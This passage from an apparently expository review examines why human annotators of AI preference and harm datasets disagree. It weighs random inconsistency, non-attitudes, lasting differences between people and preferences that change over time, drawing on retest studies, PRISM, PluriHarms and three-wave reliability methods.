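If every changed answer is treated as a reversal, a repeat rate of 68% fits both random error and the lack of a settled preference on some pairs. If people have a preference on every pair and pick the response they prefer 80% of the time, they will repeat their answer on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of pairs. If they instead have completely fixed preferences on 36% of pairs and pick either response with equal probability on the other 64%, they will repeat their answer on 36% + 32% = 68% of pairs. Asking a third time would not distinguish the two theories, because under either one people would give the same answer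 all three times on 52% of pairs. Asking ten times would distinguish them, because people would give the same answer every time on only 11% of pairs under the first theory and on 36% under the second.

The answer affects how accurate a reward model can be. If people lean one way on every pair, a perfect reward model would predict 80% of their choices. If they choose at random on most pairs, no model can predict more than 68%. The researchers kept only the strong preferences because the slight ones were so inconsistent, and their best reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong ones. By the same arithmetic, the ceiling for strong preferences is about 85% in the first case and 74% in the second. The retest can't distinguish between the two cases, so their model could be close to its ceiling or well below it.

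Experts also contradict themselves. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story. The expert did this three times for each myth, with five weeks to ten months between attempts. Kappa between the expert's own labels was only 0.17 to 0.29, even though the expert had designed the labelling scheme. Low agreement with oneself need not be random, however. In two of the myths, the expert tended to use the same labels in much the same order but start them one step earlier or later. The study covers one person doing an unusual task, so it is weak evidence about annotators in general.

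### How many raters a reliable average needs

If inconsistency is random error, averaging ratings from more people reduces it. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured how many people that takes. They took 100 conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people chatted with 21 language models and rated the responses. New participants rated two responses in each conversation on a scale from 1 to 100. Some read the responses and others heard a synthetic voice speak them, and each response got about nine ratings in each format.

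The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, which is poor by the usual standards. Three or four raters gave moderate reliability. With about nine, the figures rose to 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio, which is close to good or just past it. These numbers follow a standard formula, in which R₁ is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters:

$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}$$

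By this formula, reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take about 28 raters for text and 20 for audio. Preference datasets typically have one to five judgments per pair.

A reliable average means that another nine people from the same population would produce a similar average. It does not show that the individual raters have settled preferences, because raters who answer almost at random will produce a reliable average if they share a slight leaning and there are enough of them.

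A reliable average may also depend on how the researchers asked. Broukhim and colleagues found that the average reader and the average listener favoured the same response in only 53 of the 100 conversations, although the words were identical. Perhaps people form their preferences as they answer, and hearing a response changes what they want from it. But the averages may also be worse at identifying the better of two responses than their reliability suggests. The reliability figures cover all 200 responses, and some of the reliability may come from differences between conversations, which don't help anyone choose between two responses in the same conversation. Participants in both formats also rated whichever response came second slightly higher. Adding raters would not remove that effect, but showing the responses in both orders does.

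### Looking for non-attitudes in real feedback

Ghafouri and colleagues searched existing datasets for annotators who contradict themselves. They used PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Neither dataset includes a planned retest, so the researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within annotators.

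By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it appears, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses, although 135 had identical prompts. In the other 71, annotators gave different scores to different responses, as they are meant to. In a wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, the rate was 55%, and it hardly changed whether the prompts were loosely similar or exactly the same. Real inconsistency should become rarer as the items become more alike, so the 55% probably also reflects differences between responses.

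The best evidence is a set of 44 pairs in which the prompt, the response and the AI model were all identical. The two ratings in these pairs differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. The researchers sorted them by hand:

| Classification | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
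| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person, rated 63 and 85 |

The main criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Nobody seems likely to have strong and changing views about "Hi there! How can I help you today?", so one person's ratings of 10, 50 and 100 seem to reflect non-attitudes. The answer about Kanye West could seem either balanced or evasive, so the researchers inferred that the annotator sometimes saw it as balanced and sometimes as evasive.

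These interpretations are based on the content, and the annotators' reasons are unknown. Someone who rated a greeting 10 may have moved the slider carelessly. Ghafouri and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. But someone can pass an attention check and still rate a greeting carelessly because they don't care about greetings, so inattention and non-attitudes are hard to distinguish. The researchers also point out that all 18 pairs with generic content were non-attitudes, while none of the 18 pairs involving opinions, values or specific tasks were, and they take this as support for their categories. However, they partly used the type of content to assign the categories, so much of this pattern was bound to appear.

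The 44 pairs also cannot show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers selected them because the ratings differed, and they acknowledge that this gives no base rate.

In PluriHarms no annotator rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared seven pairs of similar prompts. For the three pairs they judged to be the same request in different words, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

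The two prompts rated 100 and 0 may not be equivalent. On average, annotators rated the first one 80 and the second one 65, so many seem to have noticed a difference. One mentions rapidly increasing reactivity and the other maximising power output, which sounds more like ordinary engineering. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. A pair about reverse-engineering software is better evidence of instability. Its two versions had almost the same average ratings, 48 and 49, yet 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. These differences must have gone in both directions and cancelled out, as random errors do, whereas a framing effect would push most people the same way.

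### Inconsistency and leniency

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the results. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect from grouping that annotator's ratings at random. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to the person's ratings, and the researchers treat higher ratios as a sign of weaker preferences. Most annotators had ratios below 1, so their ratings do depend somewhat on the theme.

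Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and their average rating was −0.65. Removing the high-ratio annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If the high-ratio annotators are the ones without settled preferences, an AI system that learns from all the annotators will be more permissive than people with settled preferences want.

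But this ratio compares ratings of different prompts, so it doesn't measure whether annotators contradict themselves. Suppose one annotator rates everything about self-harm near 100, and another gives 20 to a question about warning signs and 90 to a request for methods. The second annotator gets the higher ratio, but they may be judging each request on its merits, and might give the same ratings next month.

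The link with leniency could arise in the same way. Strict annotators give most ratings on a harmful theme near 100, which leaves much less room for variation than the middle of the scale, where lenient annotators rate. So the 13-point gap could appear even if everyone had stable preferences.

In simulations that drew five annotators for each prompt, using only the low-ratio half of the annotators flipped 17 verdicts relative to using everyone, and using only the high-ratio half flipped 11. With five annotators and a cutoff at 50, some verdicts will flip whenever the pool changes, so the useful comparison would be with the number that flip when half of the annotators are removed at random.

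### Whether a better noise model is enough

Someone could accept all of this and say that it calls for better statistics, without any new categories. Developers can extend the Bradley-Terry model so that annotators differ in how noisy they are and so that irrelevant features of the task have their own effect. A simple version is

$$P(a \text{ chooses } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_a [r(A) - r(B)] + \gamma_a z)}}$$

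Here β is how strongly annotator a's choices depend on the scores, and γ is how strongly they depend on something irrelevant, such as which response came first. The variable z is 1 if A came first and −1 if it came second. Someone who answers at random has β and γ equal to zero, so non-attitudes are a special case of the model. Developers could also let β vary between prompts, since a person may have firm views about politics but none about greetings.

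Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but reply that developers should respond to each cause differently, by discarding non-attitudes, asking better questions where people construct their preferences, and repairing faulty tasks. If a model treats all three as extra noise, developers can no longer distinguish answers that contain no information from answers that are informative only while the wording stays the same. They add that a standard noise model is poorly suited to errors that lean towards leniency. This last point is weak because of how they measured inconsistency, and because a model could give each annotator their own level of strictness.

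The objection is right about the mathematics, since a flexible enough model can represent each of these causes. But a developer has to estimate β and γ from data. If each annotator answers each prompt only once, the developer can't tell whether that person would have answered differently the next day or under another wording.

Economists have recently reopened the same argument about gambles. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) point out that error alone can make people's choices between bets disagree with the prices they put on them. Someone who prefers the safer bet might choose it 90% of the time but price it higher only 60% of the time, because they find prices hard to set. They re-examined hundreds of experiments and found that 80–90% were statistically compatible with stable preferences plus error.

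Those tests used only the overall percentages for each group. O'Donoghue and colleagues also had data that linked each person's choices to the same person's valuations. Assuming that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 datasets. The deviations had no consistent direction, so they don't simply confirm the older account of choices and prices. Most AI preference datasets resemble the group percentages, and a theory of stable preferences plus error is very hard to refute with that kind of data.

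Nobody has yet shown that discarding or downweighting inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues list this as an open question. Until someone does, filtering by their ratio is risky. If filtering mostly removes people who judge each request on its merits, it would make an AI system refuse more without making its training data more reliable.

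## Lasting differences between people

Annotators who made no mistakes and were sure of their preferences would still sometimes disagree, because people want different things. Persistent disagreement is the variation between people that remains when researchers ask each person again. Saravanan and colleagues define it by how much more often two people disagree with each other than one person contradicts their own earlier answer. Inconsistency within people accounts for all of the disagreement if the two rates are equal, and all of it is persistent if nobody changes an answer.

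### Asking the same question ten times

The clearest demonstration involves snacks rather than AI. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, re-analysed an experiment that John Clithero published in 2018. Thirty-one people said whether they preferred each of 17 snacks to a 3 Musketeers chocolate bar, and they answered ten times for each snack. Si tabulated the answers for two of the snacks:

| Prefers Fruit Snacks to 3 Musketeers | Prefers M&M's to 3 Musketeers | People |
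|---|---|---|
| Yes, all ten times | No, all ten times | 9 |
| No, all ten times | Yes, all ten times | 6 |
| Yes, all ten times | Yes, all ten times | 7 |
| No, all ten times | No, all ten times | 4 |
| Any other pattern | | 5 |

Nine people ranked Fruit Snacks above 3 Musketeers and 3 Musketeers above M&M's every time, and six always ranked them in the reverse order. Random error does not explain this well. If each answer had a 5% chance of being a mistake, only about 11 of the 31 people would have been fully consistent in both comparisons, but 26 were. Some people may have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them to be consistent. Most adults also already know which snacks they like. So the experiment shows that lasting differences exist, but it does not measure how common they are among people who judge long AI responses.

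The same people also chose once between every pair of snacks, much as annotators do. Among them, 84% chose KitKat over M&M's and 58% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those figures predicts that 88% would choose KitKat over Fruit Snacks, but only 61% did. Perhaps people find chocolate and fruit hard to compare, and so choose between them more randomly. Si shows that lasting differences between people also explain the figures equally well, with no randomness. For example, 58% of people might prefer KitKat to M&M's and M&M's to Fruit Snacks, while most of the rest put Fruit Snacks first. When asked repeatedly, these people hardly changed their answers, which favours lasting differences.

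### Evidence from AI outputs

No large study of AI outputs has a design like this. Researchers instead use people's backgrounds, or patterns across many different items, to infer that differences last.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI, then held about six conversations each: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider.

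In Kirk and colleagues' survey, people largely agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They agreed much less on the importance of value alignment itself, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. People also differed when they asked the same question. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?", and they preferred different answers. Kirk and colleagues write that such differences "persist", meaning that they remain when people give the same prompt, not that they last over time. The participants also saw answers from different models, so they were not all judging the same answers.

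Among Americans in PRISM, the most popular model was rated highest in only 45% of the conversations where it appeared, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four models. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. That is plausible, but the 45% is weak evidence of lasting differences, since one person may prefer different models on different topics or rate carelessly. Regional differences are also uncertain. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, but rankings were noisy even for random samples of 100 participants. PRISM has no planned repeats, only accidental ones that Ghafouri and colleagues found.

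*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose from the same four responses to each prompt as everyone else who saw it. Two responses leaned towards opposite sides of a known divide in values, one was balanced, and one was the ordinary output of a Llama model. Most of the prompts concerned two divides that political scientists had found in worldwide surveys: secular against traditional values, and self-expression against economic and physical security. For example, a traditional response to someone struggling with a loss might offer the support of faith, and a secular one might say that healing takes time.

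The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 along its divide and averaged each person's scores. Most averages were near the middle, but in every country many people fell on each side of both divides. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely. In English, nearly all of the models' scores were in the secular and self-expressive region, which contained only 41% of the human scores.

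Part of the spread between people must be chance. Each person saw about 14 prompts on the two divides, or about seven on each if the prompts were evenly split. Someone who picked at random among the three value-labelled responses would average 0.5, give or take 0.15, so even people with no lasting values would scatter across both sides of both divides. The survey has no repeats, but splitting each person's prompts in half and comparing the scores from the two halves would show how much of the spread is lasting.

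The models' one-sidedness doesn't depend on this. When the researchers sampled four responses from one model, 60–80% of the sets contained no traditional response, or none that favoured security. Annotators can't reveal different values if every response leans the same way. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this with an AI judge standing in for annotators who held one particular value. Models trained on its choices between ordinary responses barely moved towards that value. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four responses representing diverse values, the models trained on the judge's choices beat their original versions about 70–90% of the time. So little disagreement in a preference dataset may only mean that its responses were too similar.

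They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas PRISM generally has one person per prompt.

### The prompt, the person and the combination

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, tried to work out where differences in harm ratings come from. They had 100 Americans rate the same 150 prompts, most of them deliberately borderline, and collected each person's demographics, moral views and personality measures. They then calculated how much of the variation in ratings these facts could explain:

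| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt, such as the type of harm | 27% |
| Traits of the person | 2.3% |
| Traits of the person and combinations of those traits | 6.9% |
| Prompt features, traits and combinations of the two | About 30% |

The prompt clearly matters most, but the 2.3% leaves out part of the person's contribution, since someone may be strict for reasons that no survey question covers. The list of prompt features is also incomplete, since a richer description taken from a language model's internal activity explained 39% of the variation. The unexplained variation includes random error and differences in how particular people react to particular prompts. The data can't separate these two without repeated responses from the same person to the same prompt.

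The measured interactions between people's traits and prompt features were very small. In the largest, a one-standard-deviation increase in both the trait and the prompt feature changed the rating by 0.036 standard deviations beyond their separate effects. Li and colleagues report that 10 of 13 traits predicted ratings, with more educated people, for example, giving lower ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks because their model has a term for each prompt but none for each person, so it treats one person's 150 ratings as 150 independent pieces of evidence about education.

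A person's earlier ratings predict their other ratings much better than their traits do. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 25.4 points when it was given everyone's average ratings instead. This improvement is the best evidence of lasting differences in the three studies, because random error on some prompts wouldn't help to predict ratings of others. But participants typically finished the task in about an hour, so the result doesn't show that the differences last for months.

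The improvement could also come partly from how people use the scale. Some people give higher numbers to everything, and this habit can be very stable. In *VetScore* (2026), annotators rated the potential harm of claims in answers to veterinary questions and agreed only moderately, with an alpha of 0.467. But a statistical model of each annotator's strictness ranked them from lenient to strict with a reliability of 0.99. This figure comes from patterns across many claims, not from repeated ratings.

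People who differ only in strictness agree about which of two things is worse. In *DisaBench* (2026), four people rated prompts for harm to disabled people. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Differences in strictness matter when a developer has to decide where an AI system should start refusing, but much less when annotators only choose the better of two responses.

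### Why a group average says little about its members

Suppose that a trait divides people into two equal groups and explains 2.3% of the variation in their ratings of a prompt. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a random member of the stricter group will give a higher rating than a random member of the other group 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. In a large enough sample, the gap between the averages would be statistically unmistakable, but knowing which group a person belongs to would still be almost useless for guessing their rating.

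Groups can also have similar averages while their members differ widely. In the five-country survey, the two divides in values explained little of the difference between countries, although people within each country varied greatly. A chatbot that gave every Brazilian the average Brazilian's preferred answer would do little better for Brazilians than one that gave them the average preferred answer across all five countries.

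Group averages are more useful for deciding whom to recruit, because even a small average difference can put a group at a disadvantage if its members have no say. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white Americans, Americans who weren't white tended to end up with a model they liked less than when the 100 were a representative sample.

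### When a lasting difference is legitimate

That a difference lasts doesn't make it one that developers should respect. The argument for respecting it needs four premises:

1. Both people judged the same target.
2. Each would give the same answer again.
3. Neither answer rests on a factual mistake.
4. The question leaves room for more than one answer.

If all four hold, neither person has made an error, so the developer has no grounds for correcting either of them.

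The first two premises establish a real difference to respect. Stability is a matter of degree, and Ghafouri and colleagues found no clear line in PluriHarms between consistent and inconsistent annotators. A developer can test the third premise by telling both people the relevant facts and asking them again.

The fourth premise is the hardest to test. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) places labelling tasks on a scale. Tasks at one end have a single right answer, such as counting how often the name Susan appears in a document. Tasks in the middle include classifying images, where clear instructions help but some images remain ambiguous. Tasks at the other end require people to draw on their own beliefs and experience, such as deciding whether a text is political or sexist.

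High agreement doesn't prove that a question has only one answer. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote such strict rules for labelling violence on television that annotators agreed closely. But the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Disagreement may also be milder than it looks. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that several responses to a prompt can be acceptable, so two annotators who are forced to pick one may choose differently even though each would be happy with the other's choice.

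**Stable prejudice.** One annotator always prefers the response that is colder towards immigrants, while another, given the same instructions and the same pair of responses, always prefers the warmer one. The first two premises hold, which shows only that the prejudice is real. The third often fails, because the annotator may have false beliefs about how often immigrants commit crimes. But some people keep the preference after learning the facts. Whether their answer is wrong then depends on what they were asked. If the question was "Which would you rather read?", they have truthfully reported their own taste. If it was "Which treats people fairly?", most people would say that the colder response is the wrong answer. That is a moral judgment that the other three premises don't supply, so a developer can't use this argument to exclude prejudice without first taking a moral position.

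**Expert against lay opinion.** Experts and lay people often judge different targets without realising it, for example when a doctor rates whether advice is accurate and a patient rates whether it is reassuring. When they judge the same target, the third premise usually settles the matter, as with the annotator who was impressed by the Sieve of Eratosthenes. But expertise doesn't settle questions of taste or values. The trained writers who preferred human passages may be better judges of craft, but they can't tell lay readers what those readers enjoy. The psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* were all experts, but their different clinical philosophies led them to different scores.

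Relevant knowledge can also come from personal experience, not just formal qualifications. The four raters in *DisaBench* tended to give their highest ratings to the categories closest to their own experience of disability. They may have noticed harms that other people miss, or been especially sensitive. If the harms were real, an annotator who missed them made a factual mistake, no matter how many others missed them too.

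**Harm to third parties.** One example that Li and colleagues used to generate their prompts involves a user who wants five fake one-star reviews to ruin a café's reputation. Suppose that one annotator thinks an AI system should write them and another thinks it should refuse. Both understand the request, would answer the same way next month, and know that the café would lose customers. The fourth premise arguably fails in this case because helping with fraud is plainly wrong, but reasonable people disagree about what an assistant should do in less obvious cases, such as a request for a harsh but truthful review.

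Even in those cases, a legitimate difference alone wouldn't justify giving each person the answer they want. The café owner bears the consequences but is not one of the annotators. A safety filter personalised to each user would be most permissive for the users who care least about harming others. Personalising is therefore justified only if the consequences also fall mainly on the person who asked, as they usually do when someone prefers blunt or gentle answers.

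Kirk and colleagues also ask whether feedback is legitimate when it goes against people's own interests. Their example is people who want AI systems to seem human despite evidence that this can be harmful. The third premise fails if these people don't know about the evidence. If they know about it and still want AI systems to seem human, all four premises hold, and overriding them would be paternalism, which needs a separate justification.

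### Whether disagreement is valuable in itself

Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for disagreement that reflects subjectivity or several plausible answers rather than labelling mistakes. Plank argued that researchers should stop discarding this variation, because it contains useful information. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, which Plank co-wrote with Xu and Santosh, argues that developers should preserve it as an end in itself ("Selbstzweck" in German), whether or not it improves a model, because it embodies the diversity of human values. Where only one decision is possible, the paper recommends following the example of courts, which issue a single binding ruling but also record dissenting opinions.

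In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) see a combined ethical and epistemic risk in development practices that suppress disagreement without justification. Their claim allows that suppression is sometimes justified, but developers need reasons for what they remove.

Kraus and Kroll argue that some disagreement in any dataset comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and that developers should correct it with training, practice rounds and short tasks. They reject both the view that every annotator's answer to a subjective question is equally valid and the view that such answers are arbitrary.

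The two positions are closer than they seem. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* also supports removing careless mistakes and misunderstandings, and Kraus and Kroll also want to keep differences in belief and experience. Neither position handles stable prejudice well. An annotator who sees nothing sexist in open contempt for women may have read carefully and understood the instructions, so by the standard of *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* this answer looks like variation worth preserving. Kraus and Kroll list identifying sexist language among the most subjective tasks, so their scheme would also treat the answer as informative.

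The claim that disagreement is valuable in itself is hard to accept. If everyone gave up a prejudice after learning more about the people it concerned, there would be less disagreement, but it is hard to see what anyone would have lost. A more defensible claim is that people are entitled to have their views considered, and that developers should be able to show why they overruled someone. This would justify recording a prejudiced judgment without training a model to follow it.

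The comparison with courts supports this weaker claim. Dissenting judges give reasons that later courts can examine and sometimes adopt, but an annotator's click doesn't include a reason. In Community Alignment, annotators explained 44% of their choices in their own words, and one praised a response for recognising that every child develops at their own pace. Such explanations let a developer check whether a choice comes from a factual mistake or from a different idea of what a good answer is.

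## Preferences that change over time

The argument for respecting a lasting difference assumes that each person would give the same answer again. This doesn't hold for an annotator who prefers a blunt response in March and a gentle one in June. The June answer may reflect a change of mind rather than an error, in which case the developer has to decide which answer to learn from.

### Why two measurements are not enough

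Suppose 1,000 annotators rate how much they like blunt answers, then do so again a month later, and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.56. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Random error may have lowered the ratings' reliability, which is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between people. People's preferences may also have shifted, which lowers stability, the correlation between their true preferences on the two occasions. In the simplest model, the observed correlation is reliability multiplied by stability.

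When annotators rate the same items twice, the correlation between their two sets of ratings is the reliability of the ratings multiplied by the stability of the annotators' preferences. A correlation of 0.56 could therefore mean a reliability of 0.56 with unchanged preferences, perfectly reliable ratings with a stability of 0.56, or about 0.75 for each. Recruiting more annotators would make the correlation more precise but wouldn't separate reliability from stability. Asking again after an hour leaves little time for preferences to change, but many people will remember their first answer and repeat it.

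Another approach is to ask people why their answers differ. Smith and Stephenson, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, describe how the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, did this for 17 questions in the early 1970s. Changed circumstances or opinions accounted for almost half of the conflicting answers, and errors and guesses for about two-fifths. Interviewers and coders had caused about a quarter of the conflicts. Some of the explanations were also wrong, because people reported a real change in things that can't change, such as where they had lived at age 16.

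### The three-wave method

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed how measuring people three times can separate random error from real change. Random error weakens the correlation between any two measurements by the same amount, however far apart they are, whereas real change builds up over time. If the first measurement correlates less with the third than with the second, people have probably changed.

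Write R for reliability, and s₁₂ and s₂₃ for the stability between neighbouring waves. The three observed correlations are then r₁₂ = R × s₁₂, r₂₃ = R × s₂₃ and r₁₃ = R × s₁₂ × s₂₃. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{r_{12} \times r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

Dividing r₁₃ by this reliability gives the stability from wave 1 to wave 3:

$$\text{stability}_{13} = \frac{r_{13}^2}{r_{12} \times r_{23}}$$

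Two groups of annotators can look identical over any two neighbouring waves and still differ completely:

| | r₁₂ | r₂₃ | r₁₃ | Reliability | Stability, wave 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Group 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

In group 1, nobody's preferences have changed and the ratings are noisy, so the developer should average all three waves. In group 2, the ratings are fairly reliable but people's preferences have changed, so an average would mix what they want now with what they used to want. Converse's voters, whose answers were as predictable over four years as over two, resemble group 1. Heise's method can't show whether those voters had real preferences, because badly reported preferences and non-attitudes both lower reliability.

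Correlations also measure only people's positions relative to each other. If every annotator came to like blunt answers 10 points less, all three correlations would stay the same and the formula would still give a stability of 1. A developer therefore also needs to compare the averages.

*Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) applied the method to 265 questions that the General Social Survey had put to the same people in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The median reliability was 0.92 for questions of fact but only 0.66 for attitudes. Reliability was 0.84 for beliefs about sex and sexuality and 0.49 for beliefs about race. Judgments of AI responses are more like attitudes than facts, so a developer should expect a good deal of error in them even when people's preferences don't change.

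### How the assumptions fail

Heise's formulas depend on three assumptions:

- Reliability is the same in every wave.
- A person's next preference depends only on their current one, and not on any they held before it.
- Errors in different waves are independent of each other and of the person's real preference.

The first assumption fails if annotators become more careful with practice. The first formula then gives the reliability of only the middle wave, and the second no longer gives the stability.

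Hout and Hastings suspect that the 2007–09 recession broke the second assumption for questions about work. Someone who had a job in 2006 and lost it by 2008 was probably more likely to be working in 2010 than someone who had been out of work all along. An annotator might similarly adopt a new preference and then return to an old one. Suppose that reliability is 0.75 and stability is 0.75 between neighbouring waves, as in group 2. If some people return to their old preferences, the true stability from wave 1 to wave 3 might be 0.70 instead of 0.56. The formulas would then give a reliability of about 0.60 and a stability from wave 1 to wave 3 of about 0.87, so the developer would mistake much of the real change for error.

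*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999), a study of this kind of model, confirmed the problem with real and simulated data. It reports that even minor violations of the second assumption can greatly bias the reliability estimate, and that estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, especially when stability is low. With 100 annotators, an r₁₃ of 0.42 has a margin of error of about 0.16. Even if the other two correlations were exact, the reliability in group 2 could be anywhere from 0.54 to an impossible 1.21. Hout and Hastings got some values above 1, including 10.0 for one question.

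The third assumption fails when annotators remember their earlier answers or make the same mistake every time, like the annotator impressed by the Sieve of Eratosthenes.

A good statistical fit doesn't show that a model's assumptions hold. Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976), in *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, used a citation index to count the articles that 240 chemists published in each of four years. The fourth year of data made it possible to test the model's fit, which was very good. But the model gave a reliability of about 0.64 and a year-to-year stability of about 0.95. This would mean that clerical errors caused over a third of the variation in the counts, and that chemists' relative output barely changed from year to year, neither of which is believable.

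Hargens and colleagues then added a count from a second index and tried a different model, in which each chemist has a fairly steady propensity to publish and the number of articles varies around it. In this model, the index measured a year's articles with a reliability of about 0.94 and the propensity to publish with a reliability of about 0.64. The original model had treated real fluctuations in output as clerical error. A version of the original model with correlated clerical errors fitted the data exactly as well as the new one, so the researchers had to choose between them on plausibility.

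Smith and Stephenson make the more general point that the method counts a real change as error if the change doesn't last from one wave to the next. An annotator who usually likes thorough answers may be in a hurry today and really want a short one. A developer studying lasting preferences can treat that as noise, but an assistant answering that person today shouldn't.

### What can change besides a preference

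Even when an answer has really changed, the preference behind it may not have. An annotator may read the criterion differently after the developer explains that "helpful" includes being brief, so that the old and new judgments are about different things. They may have become better at the task and now notice mistakes they used to miss. They may also have learned what happened after a response was used. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that developers collect feedback at the moment of interaction, before anyone knows the result of acting on the response. If a traveller praises an itinerary and then rates it poorly after it makes them miss two trains, their preference for a workable itinerary hasn't changed.

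*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether annotators become more skilled as they work. Its 25 annotators looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues aimed at adolescents. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch.

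On average, annotators kept only 65% of their original labels for a technique, although the total number of labels hardly changed (1,821 before and 1,816 after). Many of the changes went in one direction, which would be unlikely from random error alone. Annotators used "liking" 25% less and "labeling" 46% more, and the most common change was from "liking" to "labeling". They also worked faster the second time (5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6) and were more confident. Yet they found the work more demanding and rated their own performance lower, which Markiewicz and colleagues interpret as a sign that the annotators had learned enough to notice their mistakes.

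It is less clear that the later labels were better. Agreement between annotators barely rose, from an alpha of 0.319 to 0.327. The researchers also gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples and tested how closely its labels matched the annotators' labels on the other dialogues. The score was 0.521 with the early labels and 0.536 with the later ones. But there were no independent correct answers to test against, and the same annotators had written the test labels after finishing the first round. The later examples may have worked better because they reflected habits the annotators had since adopted, whether or not those habits were improvements.

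The study also can't show whether annotators became more skilled or just came to interpret the task differently. After the first round, the researchers held a session to answer annotators' questions and clear up misunderstandings. They avoided discussing particular dialogues, but the session could still have changed how annotators understood the techniques. A group that attended the session and then waited two weeks without practising would have shown how much of the change came from practice.

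### Changing judgments about who gets a kidney

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how people's moral judgments change over days. They asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including number of children, years on the waiting list, past drinking and years of life to be gained. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

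When people saw the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer about 6% of the time if nearly everything favoured one patient, and up to 20% of the time if the considerations conflicted. Random departures at the 20% rate could also explain the changed answers in the three-day retest of chatbot responses. The researchers pooled repeats within a session and repeats across sessions instead of comparing them, which would have shown how much more people's answers changed between days than within a single sitting.

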